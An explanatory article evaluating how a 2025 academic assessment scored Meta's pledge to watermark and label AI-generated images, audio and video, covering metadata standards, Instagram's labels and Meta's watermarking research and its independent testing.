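# How Stanford's 2025 Assessment Scored Meta's AI Watermarking and Provenance Pledge

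## What Meta promised and how the assessment scored it

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that seven AI companies had made eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust. Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, was among them, along with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The fifth commitment is to help people tell when AI has made a picture, video or recording.

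In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues, a team of four from Stanford, Brown and Harvard, assessed all sixteen signatories by what each had made public about its own conduct. They gave Meta four points out of four for its watermarking and provenance pledge. Meta did not earn full marks on any of the other seven commitments, and it scored zero on the security of model weights (the learned numbers that make up an AI model). The significance of the perfect score depends on what Meta promised and what the researchers accepted as proof.

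### The text of the pledge

The pledge is one paragraph of the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), a short document that lists all eight commitments. The companies agreed to develop and deploy mechanisms that let users know whether audio or visual content came from AI. These could include "robust provenance, watermarking, or both". A company could therefore keep the pledge by attaching a record of where the content came from and how it was made (provenance), by hiding a signal in the pixels or sound (watermarking), or by doing both. The pledge does not cover text, such as a chatbot's written answers.

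The companies also agreed to build tools or APIs (interfaces that other people's software can call) for checking whether a file came from their own system. The watermark or provenance record should identify the service or model that made the content, but need not identify the user. A viewer who saw a mark reading only "AI" would know that a picture was synthetic, but not whether Meta's generator had made it. The companies also agreed to work with each other and with standards bodies, "as appropriate", towards a shared technical way of telling AI content from content that users made themselves.

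Where the commitments mention particular models, the White House limited them to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan as examples of that frontier, and OpenAI's DALL-E 2 as the example for image generation. It named no speech or video generator, so the threshold for those is unclear. It also did not explain how to determine whether one image model is more powerful overall than another. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, interpreted the limit to mean that the commitments would cover only the next generation of models.

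The duty to mark content also applies only to systems "introduced after the watermarking system is developed". Read literally, this lets a company delay the duty by delaying the watermarking system, although the opening promise to "develop and deploy" one suggests otherwise.

Whatever model it uses, a company does not have to mark content that is "readily distinguishable from reality", or content it has designed to be easily recognised as the product of its own AI, such as an assistant's default voice. An obvious cartoon would probably qualify for the first exemption, but a photorealistic picture of a street protest would not. The pledge is presumably meant for pictures of that second kind.

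Meta signed the July 2023 version of the pledge, which covers models more powerful than the industry's best at the time. The September 2023 version, in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, uses the same wording for the pledge but covers models more powerful than the signing company's own best model at the time.

Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out that the announcement of the commitments contained no compliance mechanism, but that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has acted before against companies that broke public promises. The signatories meant them to last until regulation covered much the same issues. The commitments remained in place after the government rescinded the Biden administration's executive order on AI, as Wang and colleagues note in the conference version of their paper.

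### What counted as proof

The White House did not specify how to decide whether a company had done enough. Wang and colleagues therefore turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, or indicators, each taken from the original wording and worth one point. Each commitment has between two and seven indicators, and the watermarking and provenance pledge has four. Scoring sixteen companies on all 30 indicators produced 480 scores.

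To find evidence, the researchers first collected each company's main documents, such as blog posts, technical reports, model cards (short factsheets about a model) and product policies. They then ran a scripted search through Perplexity, an AI search service, asking what each company had done under each indicator since the beginning of 2023, and reviewed the linked pages. The cutoff was 31 December 2024. They counted only what a company had deliberately published about itself, not leaks, press reports or outside analysis.

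Leaving out outside analysis is a serious restriction when scoring a promise about labels. If someone had uploaded a hundred AI-made pictures to Instagram in 2024 and counted how many were labeled, the result could not have changed Meta's score.

A score of 1 means that the search found enough public documentation to show that the company had done what the indicator describes. A score of 0 means that the search did not, so a company that kept its word without documenting it publicly could still receive a 0. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. They still defend relying on disclosures, because the commitments were public and high-profile and the companies had spoken in favour of transparency. They also consider the method fairer for comparing companies, since each one controls its own score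 by deciding what to publish. The drawback is that a well-documented research project can earn the same credit as a working product.

Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), which the paper calls substantial agreement, and the whole team resolved the other 117 through discussion. The agreement rate is less impressive than it looks, because two people choosing yes or no by coin toss would agree about half the time. The researchers attribute the disagreements mainly to ambiguous wording in the commitments and uneven detail in company documents.

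Wang and colleagues used yes-or-no scores to break each commitment into pieces that a scorer could decide, with less room for personal judgement than on a sliding scale. They concede that the method is "potentially reductive", and they released their evidence so that others could score it differently. One drawback is that, under the pledge, a company gets no partial credit for a watermark it has invented but not switched on, or for a label that appears on still images but not on video.

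### The evidence behind Meta's four points

The researchers published a criterion for each indicator and a short justification for each score. For Meta and the pledge, they come to this:

| Indicator | What a company had to do | Evidence credited to Meta | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust provenance or watermarking for audio | Develop and implement a provenance or watermarking system for audio from "any of their publicly available AI models" | Meta introduced AudioSeal, a watermarking technique for detecting AI-generated speech | 1 |
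| Robust provenance or watermarking for visual content | The same, for visual content | Meta put visible indicators on photorealistic AI images | 1 |
| Tools or APIs to check whether content came from the company's system | Develop tools that verify whether the company's own tools made a piece of content | Meta mentioned building tools to identify "visible markers at scale", following the C2PA and IPTC standards | 1 |
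| Work with industry peers and standards bodies | Collaborate on a standard technical framework for authenticating content | Meta worked with partners in the Partnership on AI on provenance standards | 1 |

The criteria are looser than the pledge. Two indicators have "robust" in their names, but their criteria omit the word, so no company had to show that its mark survives a crop or a screenshot. No indicator or criterion covers the pledge's duty to identify the service or model. Both texts also use the word "any," but in the pledge it means that content from every system in scope should carry a mark, while under the criteria a company could apparently earn the point by marking the output of just one.

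Even by the looser standard, the evidence for audio is thin. A company had to "implement" a system as well as develop one, and the researchers name a technique in their justification but no Meta product that used it. The point for images is better supported, since users could see the labels on photorealistic pictures, which the exemptions don't cover. It is debatable, though, whether words on a picture amount to a provenance or watermarking system. The researchers also list a Meta page on Stable Signature, an invisible watermark for images, among their sources, but they base their justification on the visible indicators.

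Meta's point for checking tools is the hardest to reconcile with the researchers' other scores. Meta had said it was building tools to read markers that follow C2PA and IPTC, two technical standards for recording a file's origin. On the security of model weights, Meta had said it intended to set up insider threat detection, and Wang and colleagues gave it 0 because it offered no evidence of having done so. Apple intended to label AI images in their metadata, the information stored in a file alongside the picture, and also got 0 for lack of evidence. The researchers may have counted "building" as a step beyond "intending", but the published criterion doesn't make that distinction. It requires tools that verify whether the company's own systems made a file, which is different from a general tool for reading other companies' markers.

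Google, OpenAI and Amazon had done more than Meta on this indicator but received the same single point. Google had SynthID, which both watermarks content and identifies it. OpenAI had built a tool that estimates how likely it is that DALL-E 3 made an image, and Amazon had an API that detects the watermark of its Titan image generator.

Meta's work on standards is much harder to dispute. The pledge requires only work "towards" a common framework, so Meta can meet it by taking part in the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, civil society groups and researchers.

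### Where the score puts Meta among the sixteen

Meta scored 20 of 30 indicators, or 66.7%, level with Amazon and behind OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Four of those points, a fifth of Meta's total, came from the indicators for the pledge. They did little for Meta's standing because nearly all the other companies earned them too. Excluding those four indicators, Meta scores 16 of 26, or 61.5%, and the average across all sixteen companies falls from 53.3% to about 47%, so Meta's lead over the average grows slightly, from 13 percentage points to 14.

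Fourteen of the sixteen companies scored 100% on the pledge. The researchers gave eight of them (Anthropic, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce and Scale AI) all four points on the grounds that their models make no audio or images. They acknowledge that such companies satisfy the indicators "vacuously". Amazon likewise received its audio point because its Nova models had no audio capabilities.

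That leaves the eight companies whose records the researchers examined. Adobe, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI scored 100%. Stability AI scored 75% because it had published nothing that the researchers could credit for audio, and Apple scored 0%. The average for the eight is about 84%, still higher than for any other commitment. The default therefore doesn't fully explain the high marks, but six perfect scores out of eight suggest that the standard was easy to meet.

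### A flagship that makes no pictures

Under the rule applied to Cohere and IBM, Meta would have received four out of four even without the evidence in the table above. Those two companies received full marks because their "flagship models do not generate audio or images". Where an indicator concerned a specific model, Wang and colleagues scored each company on its flagship, meaning its most prominent or capable model at the end of 2024. For Meta they listed Llama 3.3, which takes in and produces only text.

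The researchers did not apply the rule to every company whose flagship is a text model. Apple's listed flagship is the Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models, but Apple got 0% because they counted it as a company with audio and visual models. When discussing the results, they describe the default as being for companies that do not develop such models. Meta does not qualify under that wording and has to earn its points, though it would qualify automatically under the wording used for Cohere and IBM.

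Making Meta earn the points is surely the better approach. A pledge about pictures and sound applies to the products that make them, so judging Meta by a text model would make the pledge meaningless. The flagship rule also fits poorly with the text that Meta signed. Wang and colleagues justify the rule partly by the September 2023 version, which refers to each company's most advanced model, and partly by the flagship models named in July. But the flagship that the White House named for images in July was DALL-E 2, and Meta's counterpart to that would be its own image generator, not Llama. The researchers do allow that the commitments may also cover models other than the flagships.

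### The researchers' own doubts

Wang and colleagues found some commitments so vague that they gave credit for constructive steps that met a minimum standard, even where the company was also doing something that worked against the commitment. They give the example of Meta, which received the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The watermarking and provenance pledge is more specific than "protect children", but equally generous scoring would let a company earn full marks for labelling some AI images while missing many others.

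The researchers question whether such high-level commitments mean much. They recommend that future commitments state the goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it, fit the duties to each company's role, and require companies to report, for instance six months after signing. They also warn against taking a company's own account of its compliance at face value. Meta claimed to fulfil the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. The researchers did not count this because they were looking for information shared beyond what was already public. They instead gave Meta credit for its membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association.

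Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review made a simpler check in July 2024, on the first anniversary of the commitments. She asked the seven original signatories what they had done, received answers from all but Inflection, and added comments from outside researchers. According to Wang and colleagues, she found that companies had taken real steps on technical measures such as watermarking, but found less evidence of progress on information sharing, third-party reporting and public reporting. They consider their own findings largely consistent with hers. Heikkilä worked mainly from the companies' brief replies and the assessment used their publications, so the two checks are not fully independent, and on watermarking both depend heavily on what the companies said about themselves.

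## Labels and file metadata on Meta's AI images

Outsiders can check part of what Meta says about its AI images by reading the files' metadata. In February 2024 the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which maintains a set of standard metadata fields for photographs, examined a picture from Meta's image generator, Imagine with Meta AI. IPTC's metadata viewer showed that the picture's Digital Source Type field held the value "trainedAlgorithmicMedia", the standard's term for media that a trained AI model has generated.

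### From Meta's generator to the feed

The day before IPTC published its check, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that Meta marked its AI images with visible markers, metadata in the files and an invisible watermark. He argued that using both metadata and a watermark made the hidden marks more robust and helped other platforms identify the images.

The visible mark was the phrase "Imagined with AI". According to an Instagram help page from mid-2024, a picture made with Meta's own tools and posted directly might carry this mark, or Instagram might add an AI label on or above the post. If the user downloaded the picture and uploaded it again, Instagram checked the file for "industry-standard signals", which would include the IPTC field, and added the label it also used for other companies' AI pictures. That label was part of the app's display, so anyone who saved the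 picture from the feed would get it without the label.

They might not get the metadata either. IPTC pointed out that uploading pictures to Facebook or another social platform was one of the main ways they lost their metadata, and hoped that Meta would stop removing it. A platform can read the field before discarding it, so the removal doesn't necessarily affect Meta's own labels. But the next platform receives the picture without the field that was supposed to help identify it.

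### Pictures from other companies' tools

Clegg's announcement on 6 February 2024 was mainly about images made with other companies' tools. Meta was building tools to read AI information in the IPTC and C2PA standards. It would then label images from Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Adobe, Midjourney and Shutterstock on Facebook, Instagram and Threads as those companies added metadata to them. Meta's tools could not identify images from generators that did not add this information.

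An IPTC field is an ordinary file entry that anyone with a metadata editor can write, change or delete. It has no built-in protection against false entries. C2PA, the standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, adds a signature. Its records, called Content Credentials, describe how and when someone created or modified the content. Developers often compare them to a nutrition label, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Big Tech’s watermarking plans are some welcome good news*.

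The IPTC and C2PA standards overlap. A company can write the Digital Source Type value directly into the IPTC fields or include it in a C2PA record, as IPTC reported that OpenAI had begun to do for DALL-E. Either way, the value identifies the picture as AI-made, but only the C2PA version is signed.

To sign a record, the software calculates a hash, a short string that changes if the picture changes. It stores the hash with the statements about origin and signs the whole record with a secret key. Someone checking the picture recalculates the hash and tests the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if the picture or the record has been altered. If it passes, and the person trusts the certificate that ties the key to a company, they know who signed the record and that the picture and record are unchanged.

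A valid signature does not prove that the signed statements are true. A signer can record something false or leave something out, and C2PA says its specification lets people "selectively disclose" who made or changed their content. A missing record proves even less, because the picture could be an ordinary photograph, the output of a generator that writes no records, or an AI picture whose record someone removed.

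The metadata is easy to remove. A screenshot is a new file made from the pixels on the screen, so it lacks the original's IPTC field and C2PA record. Converting a picture to another format also removes them if the software copies only the image. The C2PA signature can reveal tampering with a record but can't prevent its removal. Clegg conceded to Good Morning America that the labels would not be a "perfect solution".

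In 2024, Meta read both C2PA and IPTC metadata, but the evidence that it wrote metadata into its own images covers only IPTC. The Linux Foundation's September press release, *Meta Joins the C2PA Steering Committee* (2024), describes Meta using Content Credentials to decide which images to label, but does not mention Meta attaching them to images from its own generator. Meta's 2026 help page still refers to reading industry-standard signals, without naming them or specifying which ones Meta's own tools write. It is therefore unclear whether Meta has since begun to write Content Credentials.

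### The retouched photograph

Meta began labelling other companies' AI images in May 2024, partly because of a video of President Biden that had been edited, without AI, to suggest inappropriate behaviour towards his granddaughter. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, agreed that the video did not break Meta's rules on manipulated media, since those covered only changes made with AI. In February 2024 the Board recommended that Meta label misleading altered media instead of removing it, as Meta recounts in *Labeling AI Content* (2025). Meta applied the new label, "Made with AI", when it found an industry-standard signal in an image or when the person posting disclosed the use of AI.

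Photographers soon found Instagram's "Made with AI" label on their own work. Suppose one of them uses generative fill, an AI tool in Adobe Photoshop, to paint over a speck of dust in a landscape photo. Photoshop accurately records in the file that AI was involved. Instagram reads the record correctly and applies the label, but viewers conclude that the landscape never existed. Tests by the photography site PetaPixel found that an edit to a "tiny speck" was enough to trigger the label, according to Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers*.

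In this example, the metadata accurately recorded that AI had been used on the picture, but Meta labelled it as made by AI. A stronger signature would not have prevented that mistake. Pictures made entirely by AI could also go unlabelled if the generator embedded no signal. In *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash*, PetaPixel complained that this punished Photoshop users more than people who used full image generators such as Stable Diffusion.

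In July 2024 Meta changed the label's wording to "AI info". It said that minor edits with retouching tools had triggered the old label, which had not always matched people's expectations. The new wording was less misleading, but Meta applied it to the same pictures. Engadget reported that clicking on the label still opened a generic description of generative AI, with no details of the tool or the edit.

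In September, Meta announced a change that helped photographers. It would move the label into the post's menu when it detected that AI had only edited the content, and keep it on the post when AI had generated the content. Meta would also disclose whether a label came from a signal in the file or from the person posting. PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* noted that the July change had not altered which images got the tag.

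Under the new rule, the retouched landscape no longer looked like a fake, but the rule also treated removing a speck of dust the same way as inserting a person into a crowd. Inserting a person can deceive people as badly as a picture generated entirely by AI, yet if the file's signal records only a modification, the viewer has to open a menu to find out about the edit.

Few viewers are likely to do that. In *Labeling AI Content*, Meta reported that between 1 and 29 October 2024 Facebook displayed "AI info" labels more than 380 billion times and recorded some 26 million actions on them, such as clicks, or about one for every 15,000 displays. Instagram had over a trillion displays and some 60 million actions, or about one for every 17,000. Meta counted a display whenever the app showed the label, whether or not anyone noticed it, so these rates understate how often people who noticed a label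 acted on it. Even so, if so few people click on a visible label, hardly anyone will see a notice inside a menu.

### The rules in December 2026

Meta's 2026 help page keeps the September 2024 distinction between AI-created and AI-modified content. Meta shows "AI info" on the post when signals indicate that AI created the content, and in the post's menu when AI modified it. Images made with Meta's own tools may get an automatic AI label or, in some cases, a visible watermark. For ads, Meta puts "AI info" on the "About this ad" screen, which viewers open from the ad's three-dot menu, and only sometimes beside the word "Sponsored". The ad label covers images created or significantly edited with Meta's generative tools, and images created or edited with other companies' tools.

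Instagram also has labels for whole accounts. In May 2026 it introduced an optional "AI creator" label. It later told accounts that feature an AI persona to add an "AI-generated profile" label or no longer be recommended, according to MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label*. Creators who use AI tools but appear as themselves do not need the second label.

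The biggest change took effect only this month. Until December 2026, Meta required people to label photorealistic video and realistic audio that they had made or altered digitally, but not still images. The exemption probably made sense when Meta introduced it. In February 2024, embedded AI metadata was uncommon in video and audio, so Meta relied on people to disclose that content, but it expected to find signals in image files.

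On 2 December Meta announced that realistic AI images on Instagram and Facebook need a label too, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*. When Meta detects an unlabeled realistic AI post, it limits the post's reach and notifies the creator, who can add the label or request a review. It will stop recommending accounts that repeatedly break the rule. Obviously unreal content and minimally edited images are exempt.

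Extending the labelling duty to images suggests that the signals in files failed to identify many AI images. The new rule still depends on detection, because Meta can penalise only what it finds. Instagram admits that its systems "may not always get this right", and Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, expects more false positives. Harrison Dupré questions whether Meta will enforce the rule effectively, given how much unlabelled AI content is already on its platforms.

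### Does Meta deserve the image point?

Wang and colleagues based the image point on the visible indicators, which is defensible on a literal reading. Instagram calls "Imagined with AI" a "visible watermark", and neither the pledge nor the criterion requires a watermark to be hidden.

The point would still be hard to justify if Meta had only visible labels. Anyone can crop out the words "Imagined with AI," and they don't name Meta, although the pledge calls for a mark that identifies the service or model. A label that the app displays beside a post is even weaker support, since it isn't part of the image.

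The IPTC field is much better evidence. It records how the image was made, which is provenance in the ordinary sense, and Meta had put it into a working product before the cutoff. That satisfies the criterion, though not the pledge's robustness requirement. The value "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" also doesn't identify Meta, since any company's generator can write it.

The researchers could have credited the metadata without relaxing their rule against outside evidence. Meta described both the metadata and the hidden watermark in its February 2024 announcement, which the researchers cite for the point on checking tools. They appear to have misread that announcement, since their justification refers to tools that identify "visible markers", but Meta wrote "invisible markers" and meant the C2PA and IPTC data. Meta deserved the image point under the published criterion, but the researchers based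 it on the weakest of the three marks.

### Does Meta deserve the standards point?

The researchers based this point on Meta's work with the Partnership on AI, which publishes best practices for disclosing the use of generative AI. IPTC considered Meta's combination of visible and embedded marks to be in line with those practices. Meta also wrote a case study for the Partnership about the "Made with AI" episode, *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*. This is real collaboration, but the criterion is about a technical framework, and the case study's subject, what a label should tell people, is only loosely connected to that.

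Meta's seat on the C2PA steering committee fits the criterion far better, because C2PA publishes the technical standard itself. Meta joined the committee on 5 September 2024, almost four months before the cutoff. Wang and colleagues note that six of the eight companies with audio or visual models sit on the committee, including Meta, with only Apple and Stability AI absent. They gave Amazon its standards point because of its seat there.

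The announcement of Meta's membership does not identify anything that Meta contributed to the specification. PetaPixel went further that September, arguing that since Meta did not belong to the Content Authenticity Initiative, it was merely using other companies' work. But the Initiative is a separate coalition that Adobe formed to promote transparency about digital content. Meta had joined the body that maintains the standard and was already using the standard to label pictures on three of the world's largest social platforms.

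The standards point is therefore sound. A stricter indicator could have required a company to attach the standard's records to its own pictures, and public evidence from 2024 suggests Meta would have struggled to earn that point.

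## Invisible watermarks for images, speech and video

An invisible watermark stores information in the pixels or in the sound of a recording, so it can survive a screenshot or other copying that removes a file's metadata. Meta's researchers have published several watermarking methods since 2023, and the company's point for audio is based on one of them, AudioSeal.

### Hiding bits and reading them back

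Most of these methods use two neural networks. The embedder takes a picture and a message, which is a short string of ones and zeros, and calculates a faint pattern to add to the pixels. The extractor takes the marked picture, which someone may have edited since, and estimates each bit of the message. *Pixel Seal* (Souček, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta's research lab, writes the marked picture as x + αw, where x is the original, w is the pattern and α sets the pattern's strength. Raising α makes the message easier to read but the pattern easier to see.

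Developers train the two networks together. The embedder hides a random message in a picture, and software alters the picture as a user or platform might, for instance by cropping it, changing its brightness or compressing it. The extractor then decodes the message from the altered picture. Training adjusts both networks to reduce errors in the decoded message and visible damage from the watermark. After many rounds, the embedder produces patterns that survive these alterations, but it may do much worse on alterations that the developers left out.

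The goals of making a watermark invisible and making it durable conflict. A blank pattern would be invisible but carry no message, and the most durable pattern would be obvious to anyone. When Souček and colleagues trained their networks with a faint pattern from the start, the extractor got 50% of the bits right, which is no better than guessing. They had to start with a strong, visible mark and gradually fade it.

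### How many bits have to match

After a watermarked picture is edited, the extractor often gets some bits of the hidden message wrong, so whoever runs the detector must decide how many correct bits are enough to count the picture as watermarked. Suppose a company hides the same 256-bit message in every picture it generates. The extractor also outputs 256 bits for an ordinary photograph with no hidden message, and each bit has an even chance of matching the company's. On average, 128 will match, a bit accuracy of 50%.

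Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025), in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, used a threshold of 57.8%, or 148 matching bits out of 256. The chance that an unmarked file passes is the chance of getting at least 148 heads in 256 coin tosses:

P(at least k matches) = Σ C(256, j) / 2²⁵⁶, summed over j from k to 256

For k = 148 this comes to about 0.73%, or one unmarked file in 137. That rate is tolerable in a laboratory but not on a social network, where a platform that checked a million ordinary photographs would wrongly identify about 7,300 as its own AI pictures. To bring the rate down to one in a million, the platform would have to require 167 matching bits, or 65.2%. The extra 19 bits reduce false positives more than ten-thousandfold.

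The calculation assumes that the extractor's output for an unmarked file behaves like fair, independent coin tosses. Nemecek and colleagues ran two of Meta's extractors on 500 unmarked files each, and 99% of the files scored below 57.4% on one and 56.6% on the other. This suggests that the assumption is roughly right, at least for the looser threshold, though a sample of 500 cannot confirm a rate of one in a million.

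A hidden message can also identify the source of the content that carries it. If all of Meta's pictures carried a string that only Meta used, finding that string in a picture would point to Meta, as the pledge requires.

### A mark inside the image generator

*The Stable Signature* (2023) is the oldest of the Meta methods discussed here. It applies to latent diffusion models, which create a compressed version of a picture and then use a component called the decoder to turn it into pixels. The researchers started with an extractor they had already trained and made small adjustments to the decoder until every picture it produced carried a chosen message. They left the rest of the generator unchanged.

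Stable Signature was designed with open-source models in mind. Stable Diffusion, a popular open image generator, added its watermark in a separate step, which a user could disable by changing one line of code. Stable Signature has no separate step to disable, because the decoder that produces the image also embeds the watermark. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), which includes a chapter on the method, reports that the watermarks survived strong modifications to the images.

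The drawback of Stable Signature is that each message needs its own decoder. *METR* (2024), which presents a rival method, calls Stable Signature "not feasible" for services that want to mark images with the IDs of millions of different users. The pledge doesn't require user IDs, so one decoder per model would be enough.

### Finding the marked part of a recording

Meta's researchers introduced AudioSeal in 2024 to detect cloned voices. It adds a watermark to a finished recording, so it can work with any speech generator. Its detector looks for the parts of a recording that carry the watermark.

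If someone inserted one cloned sentence into a genuine ten-minute interview, labeling the whole file either real or fake would be misleading. AudioSeal's detector could locate the cloned sentence, but only if the cloning tool had watermarked its output with AudioSeal.

### Spreading the mark across a video

Video is harder to watermark than still images because marking every frame takes a lot of computing, and the compression that platforms apply to uploads removes much of the faint signal. *Video Seal* (Fernandez, Elsahar and colleagues, 2024) reduces the computing by calculating a pattern only for every fourth frame. The embedder shrinks that frame to 256 by 256 pixels and produces a pattern carrying 96 bits, which the software enlarges to the frame's original size and adds to that frame and the next three. The extractor later reads each frame separately, and the software averages the results.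 Longer gaps would save more time, but a copied pattern can leave shadows when the picture moves quickly.

To handle compression, the team included real video compression among the training alterations. They trained first on 500,000 photographs, then on a mix of photographs and short clips. In the last stage they froze the embedder and trained only the extractor, which improved how well it read the watermark without changing how the watermark looked.

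Fernandez and colleagues knew of no published video watermarking model to compare with theirs, so they adapted five image methods by copying the watermark pattern across four frames, as Video Seal does. Under compression alone, Video Seal recovered 85% of its bits, slightly behind three of the five. When the geometry of the picture changed, for instance through cropping or rotation, it again recovered 85%, against 81% for the next best method, WAM, and 68% or less for the others. When the team combined compression with a crop and a change of brightness, Video Seal recovered 73% and the others 61% or less.

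In one of those combined tests, which included cropping out half of the picture, the average result corresponded to a false positive rate just under one in a million. The researchers concluded that a detector with a one-in-a-million limit would still catch most of the altered clips. But because the average was so close to that limit, the detector could still miss many of them.

Video Seal was fast, but TrustMark, one of the adapted image methods, was just as fast with a graphics processor and faster without one. With a graphics processor, Video Seal took 0.42 seconds to mark each second of video and 0.11 seconds to read the mark, not counting the time to load and save the file. On ordinary processors, it took 1.14 and 0.69 seconds.

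### Later versions

Meta has since improved on the 2024 results. Video Seal 1.0 raised the message from 96 bits to 256, and Pixel Seal, which followed in December 2025, also hides 256. Earlier methods measured visible damage partly by comparing the marked picture with the original pixel by pixel, but this poorly reflects what people notice. A small change in a clear sky stands out more than a larger one in a patch of grass. For Pixel Seal, Souček and colleagues dropped those comparisons. They trained a second network to tell marked pictures from unmarked ones, and trained the embedder to make that network fail. They also weakened the mark in flat areas and trained on larger pictures.

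They tested the three versions on 1,000 images from Meta AI and 121 videos from Movie Gen, Meta's video generator. The percentages below are bit accuracies. In the last column, a score of 1 means that 75% of observers would notice a difference from the original.

| Version | Hidden bits | Images, geometric changes | Images, combined changes | Videos, compression | Videos, combined changes | Visible difference in images |
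|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video Seal 0.0 (2024) | 96 | 80% | 74% | 86% | 70% | 1.07 |
| Video Seal 1.0 | 256 | 83% | 69% | 89% | 63% | 0.45 |
| Pixel Seal (2025) | 256 | 95% | 91% | 86% | 70% | 0.34 |

The 2024 mark was not well hidden by this measure, which comes from a model trained on a user study. Fernandez and colleagues had themselves warned that Video Seal's marks could annoy viewers even when standard quality scores were very high.

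Pixel Seal's biggest gains are on still images. On videos with combined changes, it recovers 70% of the bits, the same share as the 2024 version. But its message is longer, so the same share is much stronger evidence of a watermark. Pixel Seal matches about 179 of 256 bits, well above the 167 needed for a one-in-a-million false positive rate. The 2024 version matches about 67 of 96, too few to meet that standard.

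### Independent tests

All of those figures come from the teams that built the methods. Nemecek and colleagues, at Case Western Reserve University, ran their own tests of AudioSeal, Pixel Seal and Video Seal 1.0. For each method, they took 500 marked files and set the detection threshold so that about 1% of unmarked files would be flagged as marked. They then made two changes that ordinary users and platforms routinely make, and counted how many marked files the detector still caught.

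Before the changes, the detectors caught every watermarked file. Afterwards, they still caught every Pixel Seal image under both changes, and 100% and 97.8% of the Video Seal clips. For AudioSeal, detection fell to 93.4% under one change and 2.8% under the other. In the latter case, the detector also flagged 3.2% of unmarked clips altered in the same way, so it could no longer tell marked audio from unmarked.

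This is a serious weakness, but the test may not show how AudioSeal performs on speech. The clips came from AudioGen, which generates sounds from text descriptions. In a smaller trial, those descriptions included a thunderstorm and a coffee machine. AudioSeal's developers had also tested it on AudioGen, so the choice was not unfair. The tests also did not include deliberate attacks. Nemecek and colleagues accept that no watermark can withstand an attacker with unlimited resources.

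In the smaller trial, with five files per method, stricter thresholds detected fewer watermarks. After a heavier alteration than in the main test, the five Pixel Seal images still matched on 61% to 74% of their bits. All five pass at a threshold of 148 matches, but only four pass at 167. The choice of threshold mattered far more for AudioSeal. At its published threshold of 0.5, the detector caught only one of five clips after the same change that 93.4% survived in the main test, where the threshold was 0.127. A company's claim that its watermark is robust is therefore hard to evaluate without the threshold and false positive rate.

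Nemecek and colleagues propose that, for sensitive uses such as elections, a detector should catch at least 90% of marked files after routine changes and wrongly flag no more than 1% of unmarked ones. Pixel Seal and Video Seal met that detection rate in the main test, but AudioSeal did not. The pledge specifies "robust" mechanisms but sets no such figures.

### Which watermarks Meta's products carry

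Good results for Pixel Seal may not apply to images made with Meta AI, because Meta has not said that it uses Pixel Seal there. At the end of 2024, Meta's AI images carried an invisible watermark, according to its announcement that February. The watermark may have been Stable Signature or something else. The research paper on Stable Signature shows that Meta had a suitable method, but not that Meta used it in its image generator.

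Slightly more is known about Meta's current watermarking. Nemecek and colleagues report that Meta watermarks images, video and audio across its AI products. AudioSeal is the only method Meta has publicly tied to those products. The source is a project page by one of AudioSeal's developers, which Nemecek and colleagues consulted in January 2026. They don't list the products or say when Meta began using AudioSeal. Meta has not documented its methods for images and video. Even Souček and colleagues, who work for Meta, write that details of its deployed watermarking are scarce. They do mention that it has uses beyond marking AI content, such as verifying who first uploaded a file.

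Video Seal appeared in December 2024, just before the assessment's cutoff, but Wang and colleagues did not include it in the evidence they credited to Meta. This did not affect the score, because the indicators have no separate point for video and Meta already had the point for visual content. Meta released Video Seal's model, code and a public demonstration, which would have been good evidence that the company develops watermarks, but not that its own video tools used them.

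### Does Meta deserve the audio point?

Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for introducing AudioSeal, and their source appears to be the research paper. The paper shows that Meta developed the system, but the criterion also requires a company to implement it. AudioSeal's developers tested it on AudioGen, a model that Meta had released to the public, and this is the best argument that Meta met the requirement. But marking test clips does not mark the clips that AudioGen's users make, which are the ones that might deceive somebody.

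Microsoft earned the same point with better evidence. It watermarks the speech customers create with its personal voice feature, so the watermark is used in a product and applied to the kind of audio the pledge covers.

Meta may well have met the criterion too. AudioSeal did reach its products, and if that happened before the end of 2024, the score is right though the justification is wrong. But the evidence that AudioSeal reached them is undated and comes from outside the assessment. Wang and colleagues should have withheld the point unless they could name a Meta product or public model whose audio carried a watermark by the cutoff.

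## Checking a file's origin, and whether labels appear in practice

The pledge also commits Meta to building tools or APIs that determine whether its own system made a particular file. For example, a newspaper that receives a photorealistic picture of a burning ballot box could use such a tool to find out whether Meta AI had generated it.

Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for the tools in its February 2024 announcement, which were meant to read other companies' markers. Meta can use such tools to identify pictures made by another company's AI, but they don't let a newspaper check whether a picture came from Meta's AI.

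### What Meta had by the end of 2024

A "Meta detector" could mean a tool that Meta runs on users' uploads, research code that it publishes, or a public service for checking whether a file came from Meta AI. At the assessment's cutoff, Meta had the first two but no public service.

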